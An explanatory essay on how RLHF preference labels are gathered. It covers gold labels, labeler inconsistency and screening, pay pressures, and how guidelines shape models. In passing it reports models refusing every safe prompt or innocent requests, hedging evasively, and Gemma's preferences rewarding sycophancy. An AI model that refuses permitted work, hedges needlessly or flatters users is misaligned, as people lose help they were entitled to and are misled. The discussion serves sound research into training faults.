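Developers test labelers against gold labels, which are judgments they treat as correct and which usually come from a researcher. Under the error model, if the researcher is right 84% of the time, a perfect labeler would fail 16% of the test, and a labeler who tended to make the same mistakes as the researcher could score higher.

A group of labelers may provide better gold labels than a single researcher. In the comparisons between summaries by one small model, the majority choice of three or more labelers matched a researcher's choice 84.4±3.3% of the time, while another researcher's choice matched it 73±4% of the time. The size of this advantage is doubtful, because the difference is about two standard errors and comes from the same data in which agreement between the groups was higher than it should have been. But an advantage makes sense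 if labelers and researchers apply the same standard, because a majority vote cancels some individual errors.

Researchers reached 95% agreement only on comparisons they had discussed, and one researcher may just have persuaded the other. If they had reached it independently, the formula would put their accuracy at about 97%.

Discussion can also resolve a disagreement either by correcting an error or by creating a standard. A researcher who points out that a summary got the poster's age wrong corrects the error of a colleague who had missed it. With the wedding-dress summaries, though, two researchers could agree on all the facts and still have to decide whether covering both worries matters more than avoiding a false statement. Their decision would create a rule, but a labeler who chose differently the day before would not have made a mistake. The 95% rate doesn't show how often discussion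 did each.

Before most of their labelers started, Stiennon and colleagues judged many comparisons themselves, had a small group of labelers do the same, discussed the disagreements, and then drafted instructions. So part of what later counted as the researchers' standard came from conversations with labelers.

Ziegler and colleagues were also reluctant to publish their own judgments of the models' outputs as results. They routinely made such judgments during their experiments, since they could trust one another to make an honest attempt, but they published only those from the accuracy check on 30 summaries of each kind. Whether a statement appears in an article is a much narrower question than which summary is best, and outsiders can check it more easily.

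### Answers without a preference behind them

Explaining a disagreement as error or as a different standard assumes that the labeler has a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper from the ICML machine learning conference, that labelers often have none. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish them from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A constructed preference contains some information about what the person values but may change with the question's wording.

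They looked for both in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers by how much they liked them. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored the harmfulness of requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model to find pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. In PluriHarms, 240 of the 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent.

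For PRISM, the paper's main text reports that 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, while an appendix reports 24,138 of 43,933 (55%) at the same similarity threshold. Neither rate cleanly measures how often people contradict themselves. Only 65 of the 136 pairs had the same prompt and the same answer, and scoring two different answers differently is not a contradiction.

The best evidence from PRISM comes from 44 cases in which a person gave the same answer from the same model scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Four more looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

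The cases show that large swings happen, but not how often, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The split between the classes also partly reflects how the researchers sorted the swings. They classed a swing as a non-attitude largely when they couldn't imagine anyone having a stable preference about the content, so every swing over a greeting predictably ended up in that class. But a rater might also score the same greeting differently after reading a much better or worse reply, or might enter a score by mistake.

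PluriHarms includes three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent despite their different wording, and 16.7% of people's scores on these pairs differed by more than 30 points. One labeler gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Those two scores are hard to explain as a considered standard. But the analysis covers only seven pairs, three equivalent and four not, and a single researcher decided which were which.

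### What removing inconsistent labelers changed

According to the paper, filtering out inconsistent labelers reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of the requests in PluriHarms. If those labelers were answering at random, random answers had determined nearly one in five of the original verdicts.

To find those labelers, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much each person's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied in random groups of requests. A ratio near 1 meant the theme made no difference to the spread. They split the labelers at the median, simulated five-person votes within each half, and compared the results with votes drawn from everyone. Drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11.

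It isn't clear how these counts produce 18.6%. If the percentage refers to only the 17 flips, the simulation covered about 91 requests. If it combines both counts, the simulation covered about 150, and removing the less consistent labelers flipped only about 11% of verdicts. The simulation also had no comparison that kept a random half of the labelers, so some of the flips may come from using a smaller pool.

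The less consistent half also gave lower harm scores, by 13.2 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues present this gap as the shift in mean ratings that filtering causes. But if the halves are equal in size, dropping one moves the overall average by only about half the gap, or 6.6 points. They also argue that the inconsistency can't be ordinary noise, since noise would not make scores systematically more lenient.

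The lean could equally mean that the filter removed people with a different standard. A theme can include both mild and serious requests. PluriHarms, for example, has one question about how a school records grades and another about what personal details it keeps on its pupils. A labeler who sees no harm in the first and a lot in the second gives widely spread scores within one theme, which the measure counts as inconsistency. Someone who scores anything about school records as harmful looks consistent. Removing the less consistent half may therefore have removed some people who judged case by case, along with some who were guessing.

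There doesn't appear to be a published reply to the paper yet, but Ghafouri and colleagues answer several objections themselves. One is that a better statistical model of noise could handle the problem. They respond that a person with no opinion and a person whose opinion depends on the wording need different treatment, which extra noise parameters wouldn't provide. Another is that the labelers weren't paying attention. They respond that the inconsistencies persist among people who passed attention checks and vary with the content and wording.

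The authors also acknowledge that both datasets use scores, while most preference data consists of choices between two answers. They agree that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Someone who scores a greeting 50 one day and 100 the next might still choose it over a rude reply every time. They consider the problem most serious for judgments about values, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral.

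They leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent labelers would produce a better reward model. Stiennon and colleagues had tried something similar with summaries and found that leaving out the labelers who agreed least with researchers did not help. Including labels that the labelers were less sure of also worked better than dropping them. Both results would be expected if the weaker labels were noisy but still right more often than wrong. The results may not carry over to questions of harm. The validation data also came from labelers, so a habit the labelers all shared would have counted as accuracy.

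To test for unstable answers, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each labeler 5–8% of their items a second time, with at least 20 others in between. They estimate that 5% repetition would add $250 to a $5,000 labeling job. Repeats would catch people who answer at random, but a labeler who chose the blunt letter or the copied summary both times would pass.

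## How labelers are selected and corrected

OpenAI and Meta have both tested candidate labelers on questions their own staff had already answered, and hired people who mostly gave the same answers. Developers also correct labelers after hiring, through worked examples, chat rooms, hidden test questions, second reviews and, eventually, removal. These methods reduce carelessness, but they can also screen out people who read closely and disagree with the researchers, because a careless candidate and a dissenting one can get the same score. For example, a candidate who always prefers a blunt letter to a landlord may be rejected if the researchers prefer a soft one.

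### OpenAI's entry test for InstructGPT

Some of the customer prompts that InstructGPT's labelers had to judge were toxic, sexual, violent or political. Ouyang and colleagues therefore wanted people who would notice sensitive content and handle it well. They chose from a larger pool of candidates using four criteria:

- **Flagging sensitive content.** Candidates marked which prompts and answers in a set were sensitive, and researchers compared the marks with their own.
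- **Ranking answers.** Candidates ranked several model answers to the same prompt by overall quality, and researchers again compared the results with their own.
- **Writing answers.** Candidates answered a few sensitive prompts that called for nuance, and researchers scored each answer from 1 to 7.
- **Self-assessment.** Candidates named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

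The researchers used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on flagging and on ranking, and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. The self-assessment had no right answer, so they made the final choice "subjectively" from anonymized results. They chose about 40 labelers.

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), a paper on labelers' discretion in judging answers, counts agreement with researchers as one of OpenAI's four criteria for selecting labelers. Two of the four measured it, and researchers also graded the written answers used for a third. Only the self-assessment didn't compare candidates with researchers. OpenAI wanted a team that could collectively spot sensitive content concerning many groups, but it couldn't legally hire contractors by demographic criteria, so it asked candidates what they knew. OpenAI therefore favoured people who judged like the researchers, while also seeking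 some variety.

The difficulty of meeting a 75% cutoff depends on the material. If a quarter of the items in the flagging test were sensitive, a candidate who flagged nothing would have scored 75%. The same cutoff could have been hard to reach on rankings, because OpenAI's researchers had agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons between Reddit summaries.

*Llama 2* (2023) describes four tests that Meta used to select labelers for its Llama 2 models. The first was a 50-minute test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. Another had 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking and writing, and candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers. A third tested quality standards, and candidates passed if they matched the preferences of several Meta team members on more than 26 questions. Candidates also wrote responses to at least six prompts. These tests probably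 covered preference labelers, since Meta introduced them as a way to choose people for its "different data collection tasks" and one test included ranking. However, *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose about their training data, warns that the tests may have applied only to people who wrote example answers, and found nothing about selection in Meta's follow-up work.

### What a 75% cutoff does to a pool

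In an invented pool of 1,000 candidates, 600 match the researchers on 80% of comparisons and the other 400 match them on 68%. Everyone takes a 50-question test, and the developer hires those who match on at least 75% of it, which means 38 questions. A candidate who matches with probability *a* passes with probability

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{i=38}^{50} \binom{50}{i} a^i (1-a)^{50-i}$$

This comes to about 81% for candidates in the 80% group and 14% for the rest. The developer hires about 488 of the 600 and fewer than 60 of the 400, so about 89% of the team comes from the group that was closer to the researchers.

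The average match rate rises from 75.2% in the pool to 78.7% in the team, which is less than the make-up of the team might suggest. A longer test would help a little. With 200 questions and the same cutoff, about 97% of the labelers with an 80% match rate would pass, along with about 2% of the others. But nobody in this pool does better than 80%, so to raise the average above that, the developer has to change how labelers judge.

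A 68% match rate can reflect different preferences rather than carelessness. A candidate as careful as the 80% group who wanted the opposite of what the researchers wanted on one comparison in five would also match 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

Researchers could easily fail this test themselves, which is a good reason to keep the cutoff soft. If one researcher graded another's answers and they agreed at the 73% rate from the Reddit summaries, the second would pass less than 40% of the time.

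### Labelers who skipped the test

OpenAI also hired a separate team from the same vendors without the entry test. These labelers produced no training data, so Ouyang and colleagues could use them to check whether InstructGPT had only learned the habits of the people who trained it. The unscreened team ranked the models much as the screened team did, and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model it was built from, at about the same rate.

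This is good evidence that InstructGPT's advantage wasn't specific to 40 people. It is much weaker evidence that screening made no difference. The screened labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and when one model is that much better, two teams with quite different standards can still both prefer it.

The teams differed more in how often their members agreed with each other. Unscreened labelers agreed 77.3±1.3% of the time, and screened labelers 72.6±1.5%. The gap is probably too large to be chance, though one might expect screening to raise agreement. The unscreened team may have judged easier comparisons, or OpenAI's search for people who knew about different groups may have made the screened team more varied. The unscreened labelers may also have shared a shortcut, which would raise agreement too, like the labelers in 2019 who preferred copied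 summaries. The two rates don't show which of these explanations are correct. They also don't measure agreement with researchers, which was the subject of half the selection criteria.

Screening may have had an effect that doesn't appear in these averages. OpenAI selected labelers mainly for how they handled sensitive content, and only about 7% of the prompts used to train the reward model contained any.

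Ouyang and colleagues also tested how well reward models predict the choices of new labelers within the screened team. They split the team into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups, and tested them on the fifth, leaving each group out once. The models predicted the left-out labelers' choices with 69.6±0.9% accuracy, compared with 72.4±0.4% for labelers they had trained on. Guessing would score 50%, so the models kept about seven-eighths of their improvement over guessing when predicting new labelers. These labelers had all passed the same entry test, so the result is weak evidence of how well the models would predict someone who had failed it.

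Both teams were also recruited through Upwork and Scale AI. People who look for online contract work in English may have more in common with each other than with the customers who wrote the prompts, so similar results from the two teams don't show that people outside this labor market would agree.

### Hiring on other grounds

Bai and colleagues selected labelers for their writing instead of filtering them by agreement. They guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge its replies better, and writing was easier to check. They began with US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, who held the site's "master" qualification. They then checked how sophisticated and varied the conversations were, but only for the most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data. Those who did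 well became regular labelers. Anthropic banned a small number of others for very poor work.

The team hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be about as useful as a smaller dataset with heavier checking. Labelers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, but the largest reward model trained on the labelers' choices agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the labelers did. This may be because much of the disagreement was noise, which a model trained on tens of thousands of choices partly averages out.

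Averaging doesn't remove a habit that labelers share. Anthropic had told its labelers that lying isn't helpful, but they often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. About 20 people did most of that labeling, and in *WebGPT*, five of the 56 contractors supplied around half of the data. In projects like these, a developer can change much of its dataset by keeping or dropping a few people.

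Some labelers now face an entry test that has no obvious connection to a researcher's judgment. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, an October 2026 article based on interviews with workers, candidates for platforms that supply labelers to AI companies sit a video interview with an AI avatar. The software assesses the technical depth of their answers, as well as their pacing, enunciation and use of filler words. Mercor, one of these platforms, claims to accept 1% to 2% of applicants. However, a person who speaks fluently about contract law can still rank two letters differently from the researcher who commissioned the work.

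### Training and feedback

In their 2020 summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues did much of their labeler selection after recruitment. They paid new labelers to work through a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, labelers immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team then kept those who met a minimum speed and a minimum rate of agreement with the researchers.

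A labeler with a different standard could pass by learning to predict what the researchers would choose. The researchers may consider that a success, since they want many people to apply one standard. But the 77% agreement in that project came from people who had seen the researchers' answers and kept their jobs partly by matching them. A random group of readers might have agreed with the researchers much less.

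Researchers kept correcting labelers after the real work began. They showed labelers cases where they had disagreed with others, held office hours, and sometimes discussed disagreements with a labeler over video. Labelers could also discuss hard comparisons among themselves in a shared chat room. A researcher's answer in a chat room can settle similar cases for everyone who reads it, including people who hadn't thought to ask.

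In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, labelers could also reply to each other's feedback. These exchanges lead labelers to agree more with each other, but they lead labelers to agree more with the researchers only if the person giving the feedback already judges as the researchers do.

Stiennon and colleagues also had a method for improving labelers' judgments without showing them the researchers' view. Labelers wrote down what they understood each summary to mean before seeing the original post. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had just read the post might miss.

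The team also used agreement with researchers to decide which labels to use when choosing between reward models. Labelers marked their confidence in each choice on a nine-point scale. For each labeler, the team estimated the confidence level above which their choices would match the researchers' 80% of the time, and kept only the choices above that level. If a labeler was often confident and often disagreed with the researchers, few of their choices would be kept.

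### Hidden questions and removal

A developer can check whether labelers are still applying the intended standard by mixing gold-label questions into their ordinary work. WebGPT's 100 shared comparisons served much the same purpose. These questions are most informative when labelers can't recognise them, because people who know they are being tested can take more care than usual for a short time.

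Gold questions, which are comparisons with a known expected answer, detect a labeler who never reads the answers much more reliably than one who sometimes rushes. Suppose a developer hides 20 gold questions in a month's work and removes anyone who matches the expected answer on fewer than 13. A labeler who normally matches 80% of the time has a 97% chance of staying, and one who clicks at random has a 13% chance. A labeler who is that careful on three-quarters of comparisons and guesses on the rest matches 72.5% of the time and has about an 84% chance of staying.

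Stiennon and colleagues fired their lowest-performing labelers. It isn't clear how much this improved the reward model, since leaving out data from labelers with poorer agreement didn't help. Perhaps the labelers' training stage had already removed the worst of them. Firing people could still have been worthwhile, because the same money could then be spent on better labels.

The team also worried that the group's standard might shift as people joined or gained experience. In most batches, it included comparisons between summaries from the same early model and summaries written by people, and tracked how often labelers preferred the model's. That rate stayed roughly constant. This check would detect a change in the labelers' standard, but not a difference from the researchers' standard that existed from the start.

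### Disputes that go up to the developers

In *CHEEMS*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) describe a stricter system they used to build Chinese preference data at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the social media company Xiaohongshu. They employed 29 professional labelers with bachelor's degrees. Two labelers independently judged each prompt's answers and had to reach 90% agreement. If they differed, they discussed it and tried to reach a consensus based on the guidelines "rather than personal judgment". Serious disputes they couldn't settle went to the data delivery team, then the data operations team, and finally the algorithm developers.

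Two labelers in the projects described earlier typically agreed on between two-thirds and four-fifths of two-way comparisons, so a 90% agreement rate probably depends on discussion. Anthropic let labelers define "helpful" for themselves, but in this system the people building the model made the final decision on the hardest disputes. If those decisions guide later cases, a few of them could affect far more labels than the developers ever saw.

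After the labelers finished, the delivery team checked 30% of the data and the operations team independently checked another 30%. Researchers then validated the final results. The reviewers could see the labels they were checking, which could tempt them to approve the labels. Wen and colleagues tried to counter this by hiding questions with agreed answers among the review tasks and letting later reviewers reject work that earlier ones had approved. They would have preferred blind reviews but didn't have enough experienced reviewers.

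This didn't eliminate inconsistency. For their benchmark, the team split each set of five answers into overlapping groups of three and gave the groups to different labelers. Sometimes the results formed a loop, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. The conflict rate for human judgments was about 20% on prompts from public datasets and 22% on requests from real users. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, it was 26% and 32%. The team's software treated answers in a loop as equally good, so a reward model tested on the benchmark isn't penalized for how it ranks them.

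### Pay, time limits and the fear of removal

Labelers in this Chinese project completed about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes, and could look up facts as they went. OpenAI paid the labelers on its summarization and WebGPT projects by the hour instead of by the task. The 19 InstructGPT labelers who answered an anonymous survey mostly enjoyed the work and thought the pay was fair, though people who disliked the work may have quit or ignored the survey.

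Labelers paid by the task earn less per hour the longer they spend reading. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour, but Mechanical Turk workers produced data much faster. When labelers pointed out that one type of model responded more slowly, Anthropic raised their pay to make up for it.

Workers have recently described much tighter conditions. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA (a union of Google workers) and TechEquity (an advocacy group), surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. Their median pay was $15 an hour, and only 30% were paid for time when no tasks were available. More than half of those given an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% said they were regularly given tasks without adequate training.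 The survey covered many kinds of data work, and a union has an interest in exposing poor conditions, but few of these workers seem to have had the paid practice and explanations that Stiennon and colleagues provided.

In *digital boss*, Salomons (2026) describes his own work, which included reviewing AI output. The platform measured his speed and could reassign a task if he went over the time limit. He considered himself a quick worker but still had to rush. A communications expert interviewed by Bianet said her client sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay for any that ran over, while tripling the number of workers.

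Reviewing work can pay less than producing it. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, circe reports that a mathematician friend earned an advertised $50 an hour for writing problems on Outlier, a labeling platform owned by Scale AI, but $25 for reviewing other people's. His work didn't involve comparing answers, but the same pay gap in a preference labeling project would give reviewers less reason to take their time.

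None of these accounts compares labels made with and without a time limit, so they don't show how much time pressure changes preference data. It probably pushes labelers to judge by what they can see at a glance. Checking whether a landlord really has fourteen days to pay takes several minutes, while seeing which letter is longer or sounds more confident takes seconds. A labeler who is about to lose a task, or the pay for it, has a strong reason to skip the check.

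The threat of removal can also push labelers to hide what they do. In September 2026, International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* summarized an investigation by the technology site 404 Media, in which contractors said that people had lost work on OpenAI projects for using AI to do it. OpenAI has a good reason for the ban, since a labeler who asks a chatbot to choose is recording the chatbot's preference as a person's. But reviewers were not allowed to explain why they suspected someone, in case labelers learned what to hide. The warning signs included repetitive phrasing and unusually fast work, so an honest labeler who wrote repetitively or worked fast would get no explanation to learn from. OpenAI did almost the opposite in 2020, when it gave feedback to its summarization labelers.

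One contractor, who had trained models for several companies, told 404 Media that they chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Hidden gold questions should catch anyone who usually does this. The contractor kept finding work, which suggests that they did it only occasionally or that some projects had no such checks.

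## How written guidelines carry the developer's intent

Researchers can't discuss every comparison with every labeler, so they write guidelines describing what they want. An instruction in the guidelines changes the model only if labelers apply it, the answers they compare differ in the way it describes, and the reward model learns that difference instead of something that tends to come with it, such as length. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more common. The instruction can lose its effect at any of these steps, or affect the model much more strongly than the researcher intended.

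### What InstructGPT's labelers read

Ouyang and colleagues published part of the guidelines that labelers used in InstructGPT's final evaluation. Labelers had to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, and the guidelines defined each term and listed examples of it.

Under the guidelines, a helpful answer follows the user's intention and helps them solve their task. It uses clear language, doesn't ramble, and answers the question the user meant to ask even if they worded it badly. Labelers also had to consider users in other countries, for whom "football" may not mean the American game. A model drafting a polite reply to an email shouldn't make up that the user is free next weekend, but a model writing an email to Socrates can invent whatever it needs.

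A truthful answer contains accurate information and doesn't mislead. A summary should use only what is in its source. If someone asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should correct the false premise rather than be "It's not totally clear."

Harmless has the broadest definition. An answer shouldn't cause physical, psychological or social harm to people, or damage property, the environment or institutions that people depend on. The examples rule out abusive language, bad real-world advice, and sexual or violent content that the user didn't ask for. Some faults fall under two headings, such as a made-up legal deadline, which is both untruthful and bad advice.

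OpenAI's team revised the guidelines during the project when they proved confusing or inconsistent. At first, labelers had to mark whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but this required too much guessing about how someone would use the text. The team replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the answer contained violence, insulted a protected group or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. Labelers can check these by reading the answer, though a harm that nobody thought to list may go unmarked.

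All 19 labelers who answered OpenAI's survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear, 11 of them strongly. But labelers on the project often disagreed with each other, so people can find guidelines clear and still apply them differently.

### The trade-off rule and the tenant's letter

One answer is often more helpful and the other more truthful. For most tasks in the final evaluation, labelers had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. They could prefer the more helpful answer only if it met three conditions:

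- It was much more helpful than the other answer.
- It was only slightly less truthful or harmless.
- The task didn't seem to belong to a high-stakes domain, such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

In the example of the tenant's deposit, Draft B wins by default because Draft A cites a legal deadline that the model may have made up. A labeler might judge A much more helpful, since a short letter with a deadline is more likely to get the deposit back, and might consider one wrong number a slight fault. But telling someone what deadline the law sets is legal advice, or very close to it, so A fails the third condition and B still wins.

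Suppose instead that the tenant is writing to a neighbour who hasn't returned a ladder, and Draft A gives the wrong month for the loan. The stakes are low, so a labeler who finds A much more helpful should now choose it.

When two answers were about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, labelers gave the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the end user, or marked a tie if they couldn't tell. In borderline cases, they asked themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them with the task. That question lets the labeler's own taste affect the ranking, an influence the definitions were meant to limit.

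### Helpfulness first in training

The reward model didn't learn from comparisons made under this rule, because labelers put helpfulness first while producing the training data. The published wording is therefore a better guide to what OpenAI wanted from a finished model than to what it trained InstructGPT on.

InstructGPT's behaviour fits the order of priorities used in training. When instructed to be respectful, it wrote less toxic text than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the two were about equally toxic, and when instructed to be toxic, InstructGPT wrote much more toxic text than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that following harmful instructions was perhaps their models' greatest limitation. But they didn't train a version that put harmlessness first, so the effect of the order is unknown. GPT-3 was also worse at following instructions in general, including harmful ones.

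Although its labeling guidelines ranked truthfulness below helpfulness, InstructGPT made things up less often than GPT-3 on tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt (21% of the time, against 41%). A summary with invented facts is also unhelpful, so labelers could mark it down under either criterion.

The team had practical reasons for the training order. A model that puts harmlessness first has to refuse some requests, and different applications need different refusals. The researchers also worried that a model trained to refuse might refuse innocent requests too. OpenAI ran into this problem in later projects.

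### From humility to hedging

The InstructGPT researchers suspected that instructing labelers to reward epistemic humility had contributed to the model's evasive answer to a question about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin. They presumably wanted caution where the answer was uncertain, but a labeler can recognize cautious wording without knowing enough about the subject to judge whether the caution is justified. If labelers reward the wording alone, a reward model trained on their choices can learn to do the same.

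Reinforcement learning can turn a slight lean in the labels into a strong habit. Take a labeler who sees a hedged answer and a direct one that are otherwise equally good. In the simplest version of RLHF, with a penalty of weight *β* for moving away from the starting model, the best possible policy changes the odds of hedging by a factor that depends on the hedged answer's lead in reward, Δ*r*:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{hedged})}{\pi^*(\text{direct})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{hedged})}{\pi_0(\text{direct})} \times e^{\Delta r/\beta}$$

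Here *π*₀ is the model before reinforcement learning and *π*\* is the model after it. If labelers choose the hedged answer 52.5% of the time, its reward under the Bradley–Terry model is 0.1 higher. Ouyang and colleagues set *β* to 0.02, so the odds of hedging rise by a factor of *e*^(0.1/0.02) = *e*⁵, or about 150. A model that hedged on one simple question in ten before reinforcement learning would hedge on about 94% of them afterward.

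Real training stops well short of this limit, and InstructGPT's main version also continued to train on ordinary text, which kept it closer to its old behaviour. The reward for hedging would also vary between questions. Still, the calculation makes the researchers' suspicion plausible, since an instruction that changed only a few labels in a hundred could have visibly affected the model.

Another plausible explanation is that labelers who don't know an answer prefer the cautious one without any instruction, because it is less likely to be wrong. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would have had to collect labels with and without the sentence about humility and train a model on each set.

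InstructGPT made another mistake when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. It replied that there was no clear answer, then offered several theories. The evaluation guidelines ruled out this kind of reply with the Hillary Clinton example. The researchers blamed a shortage of training prompts with false premises. If they were right, even a perfectly worded rule would have had little effect, because labelers rarely saw a comparison it applied to. The team picked both the socks and the pumpkin to illustrate known faults, so the examples don't show how common either fault was.

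### When the guidelines leave something out

In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI explained that unwanted behaviour can arise when researchers underspecify the instructions they give labelers for collecting reward-model data. The model may then give advice on committing crimes, or it may refuse innocent requests and hedge too much. An early version of GPT-4 wouldn't tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes. A later version warned about smoking and then suggested discount shops and duty-free. OpenAI presents the change as an example of fewer needless refusals but doesn't trace the original refusal to any particular instruction.

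*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, an OpenAI paper by Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), describes labelers who ranked answers to people talking about self-harm. Some favoured answers that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries. They may have thought that any hotline was better than none, and a general reminder about users abroad might not have made them think of phone numbers. The researchers observed this in one experiment and did not report how many labels were affected or test what the model learned from them.

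The same paper describes a missing instruction that clearly affected a model. Labelers collected four answers to each prompt and rated them from 1 to 7. Some prompts required a refusal, while others only sounded dangerous and should have received a normal answer. Although the labelers had detailed scoring rules and had worked on similar prompts for several months, the model refused every safe prompt in the test set after the first round of reinforcement learning.

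Mu and colleagues traced this to the choice of answers. They had told labelers to collect varied answers, but not how often the answers to a safe prompt should include a refusal. Only a third of the safe prompts had a refusal among their answers, so the data contained about three times as many refusals with good ratings as with bad ones.

If a reward model's scores depended only on whether an answer was a refusal, and refusals won three out of four comparisons in its training data, it would score refusals ln 3, or about 1.1, higher than other answers. The real reward model did somewhat better, giving refusals almost the same score as helpful answers on safe prompts. That was enough for reinforcement learning to converge on refusing, even though safety labels made up only 1% of the reward model's data.

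For each safe prompt, the researchers then replaced an answer other than the best one with a refusal from a list of about 50. A model trained on the corrected data no longer refused everything. This is much stronger evidence than there is for the hedging case, because the team changed the suspected cause and the behaviour changed too. But they didn't rewrite the guidelines and collect new labels, so it is still their own diagnosis that the missing sentence caused the missing refusals, though a convincing one because the labelers had been given no quota to follow.

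The fault in that project was in which answers the labelers compared. Every label could have been correct, so checking whether labelers agreed with researchers on those comparisons could have missed it. The team audited a sample of labels every week to look for gaps in the instructions, and had to explain several times, with new examples, what "diverse" meant. It still found this problem only after training a model.

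### Giving the rules to a model

When researchers change the guidelines, their existing labels still follow the old ones. They can discard those labels, pay for new ones, or train on judgments made under a policy they have abandoned. Mu and colleagues had one reward model trained on outdated safety labels, and the assistant trained with it refused too many safe requests.

Their solution was to apply the rules without labelers. They broke the safety policy into statements that are either true or false of an answer, such as whether it contains a short apology or criticises the user's morals. A language model estimated how likely each statement was to be true, and a simple formula turned these estimates into a reward. The researchers added this to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

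$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

Each feature *φᵢ* is based on the model's estimates, and its weight *wᵢ* sets how much it counts. Researchers labeled 518 answers themselves to tune the language model's instructions. On this set, the largest model judged the statements correctly about 94% of the time, and the smallest did so 44% of the time.

Researchers then compared the finished assistants without knowing which model had written each answer. The assistant trained on the corrected human labels gave no unsafe answers but refused about 15% of safe requests. The one trained with the rule-based reward gave unsafe answers about 3% of the time and refused about 3% of safe requests. An assistant trained only on helpfulness gave unsafe answers about 6% of the time and refused 2% of safe requests. Compared with the human labels, the rules removed most of the needless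 refusals but did not make the assistant safer.

Written guidelines work best where researchers can say exactly what they want. It is easy to check whether a response contains an apology, but Mu and colleagues doubted that they could define a good essay as easily through such checks. They suggested keeping human preferences for qualities like coherence and using rules for narrow requirements, such as a ban on slang.

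A model given a written rule can also favor what the rule discourages. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes preferences that Gemma, a Google language model, produced under the guidance of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. The constitution discourages sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. But when the researchers fitted a reward model with separate, named criteria to Gemma's choices, it gave sycophancy a positive weight.

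The weight fitted to each criterion depends on what the other criteria capture, so Gemma may have chosen warm or agreeable answers that also happened to be sycophantic. Either way, the instruction did not fully determine the preferences. The researchers also fitted a version in which bad behaviours couldn't receive a positive weight, which keeps the developer's intent by overriding the labels.

### Changing only the guidelines

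In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues called for more study of how instructions affect labels and the resulting model. To test this directly, a developer could randomly split labelers into two groups, have both compare the same answers under different guidelines, and train a model on each group's labels. Collecting the labels wouldn't be expensive. Detecting a shift from 50% to 55% in how often labelers choose hedged answers would take about 1,600 independent labels under each version of the guidelines. Detecting a shift to 52.5%, as in the hedging calculation, would take about 6,300 under each. Either test would be smaller than InstructGPT's comparison dataset.

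Published studies have tested parts of this, but a test covering every step from the guidelines to the finished assistant is hard to find. Developers may have run such tests privately, since they often revise their guidelines.

In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022), researchers wrote several sets of instructions for the same datasets. Some were vague and differed only in wording, while others added example annotations to the vague instructions. The design is close to what would be needed to test how much guidelines change a choice between two answers, but the experiment doesn't measure this because workers marked the parts of a text they thought were important.

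Other studies changed the question instead of the guidelines. *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024) had labelers judge how well a response to a concern about vaccines was tailored to an opinion. Labelers agreed on 57.3% of preferences when they compared two responses directly, but on 44.2% when the preferences came from scoring each response separately from 1 to 5. This is partly because separate scores produced ties in 19.5% of pairs, compared with 8.5% for direct comparisons.

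Ties also change the agreement expected by chance. If a tie counts as agreement only with another tie, labelers answering at random with those tie rates would agree about 36% of the time on separate scores and 43% on direct comparisons. Chance-corrected agreement therefore rises from about 0.13 with separate scores to about 0.26 with direct comparisons. Asking for a comparison seems to have improved agreement beyond the effect of removing ties, although it remained low.

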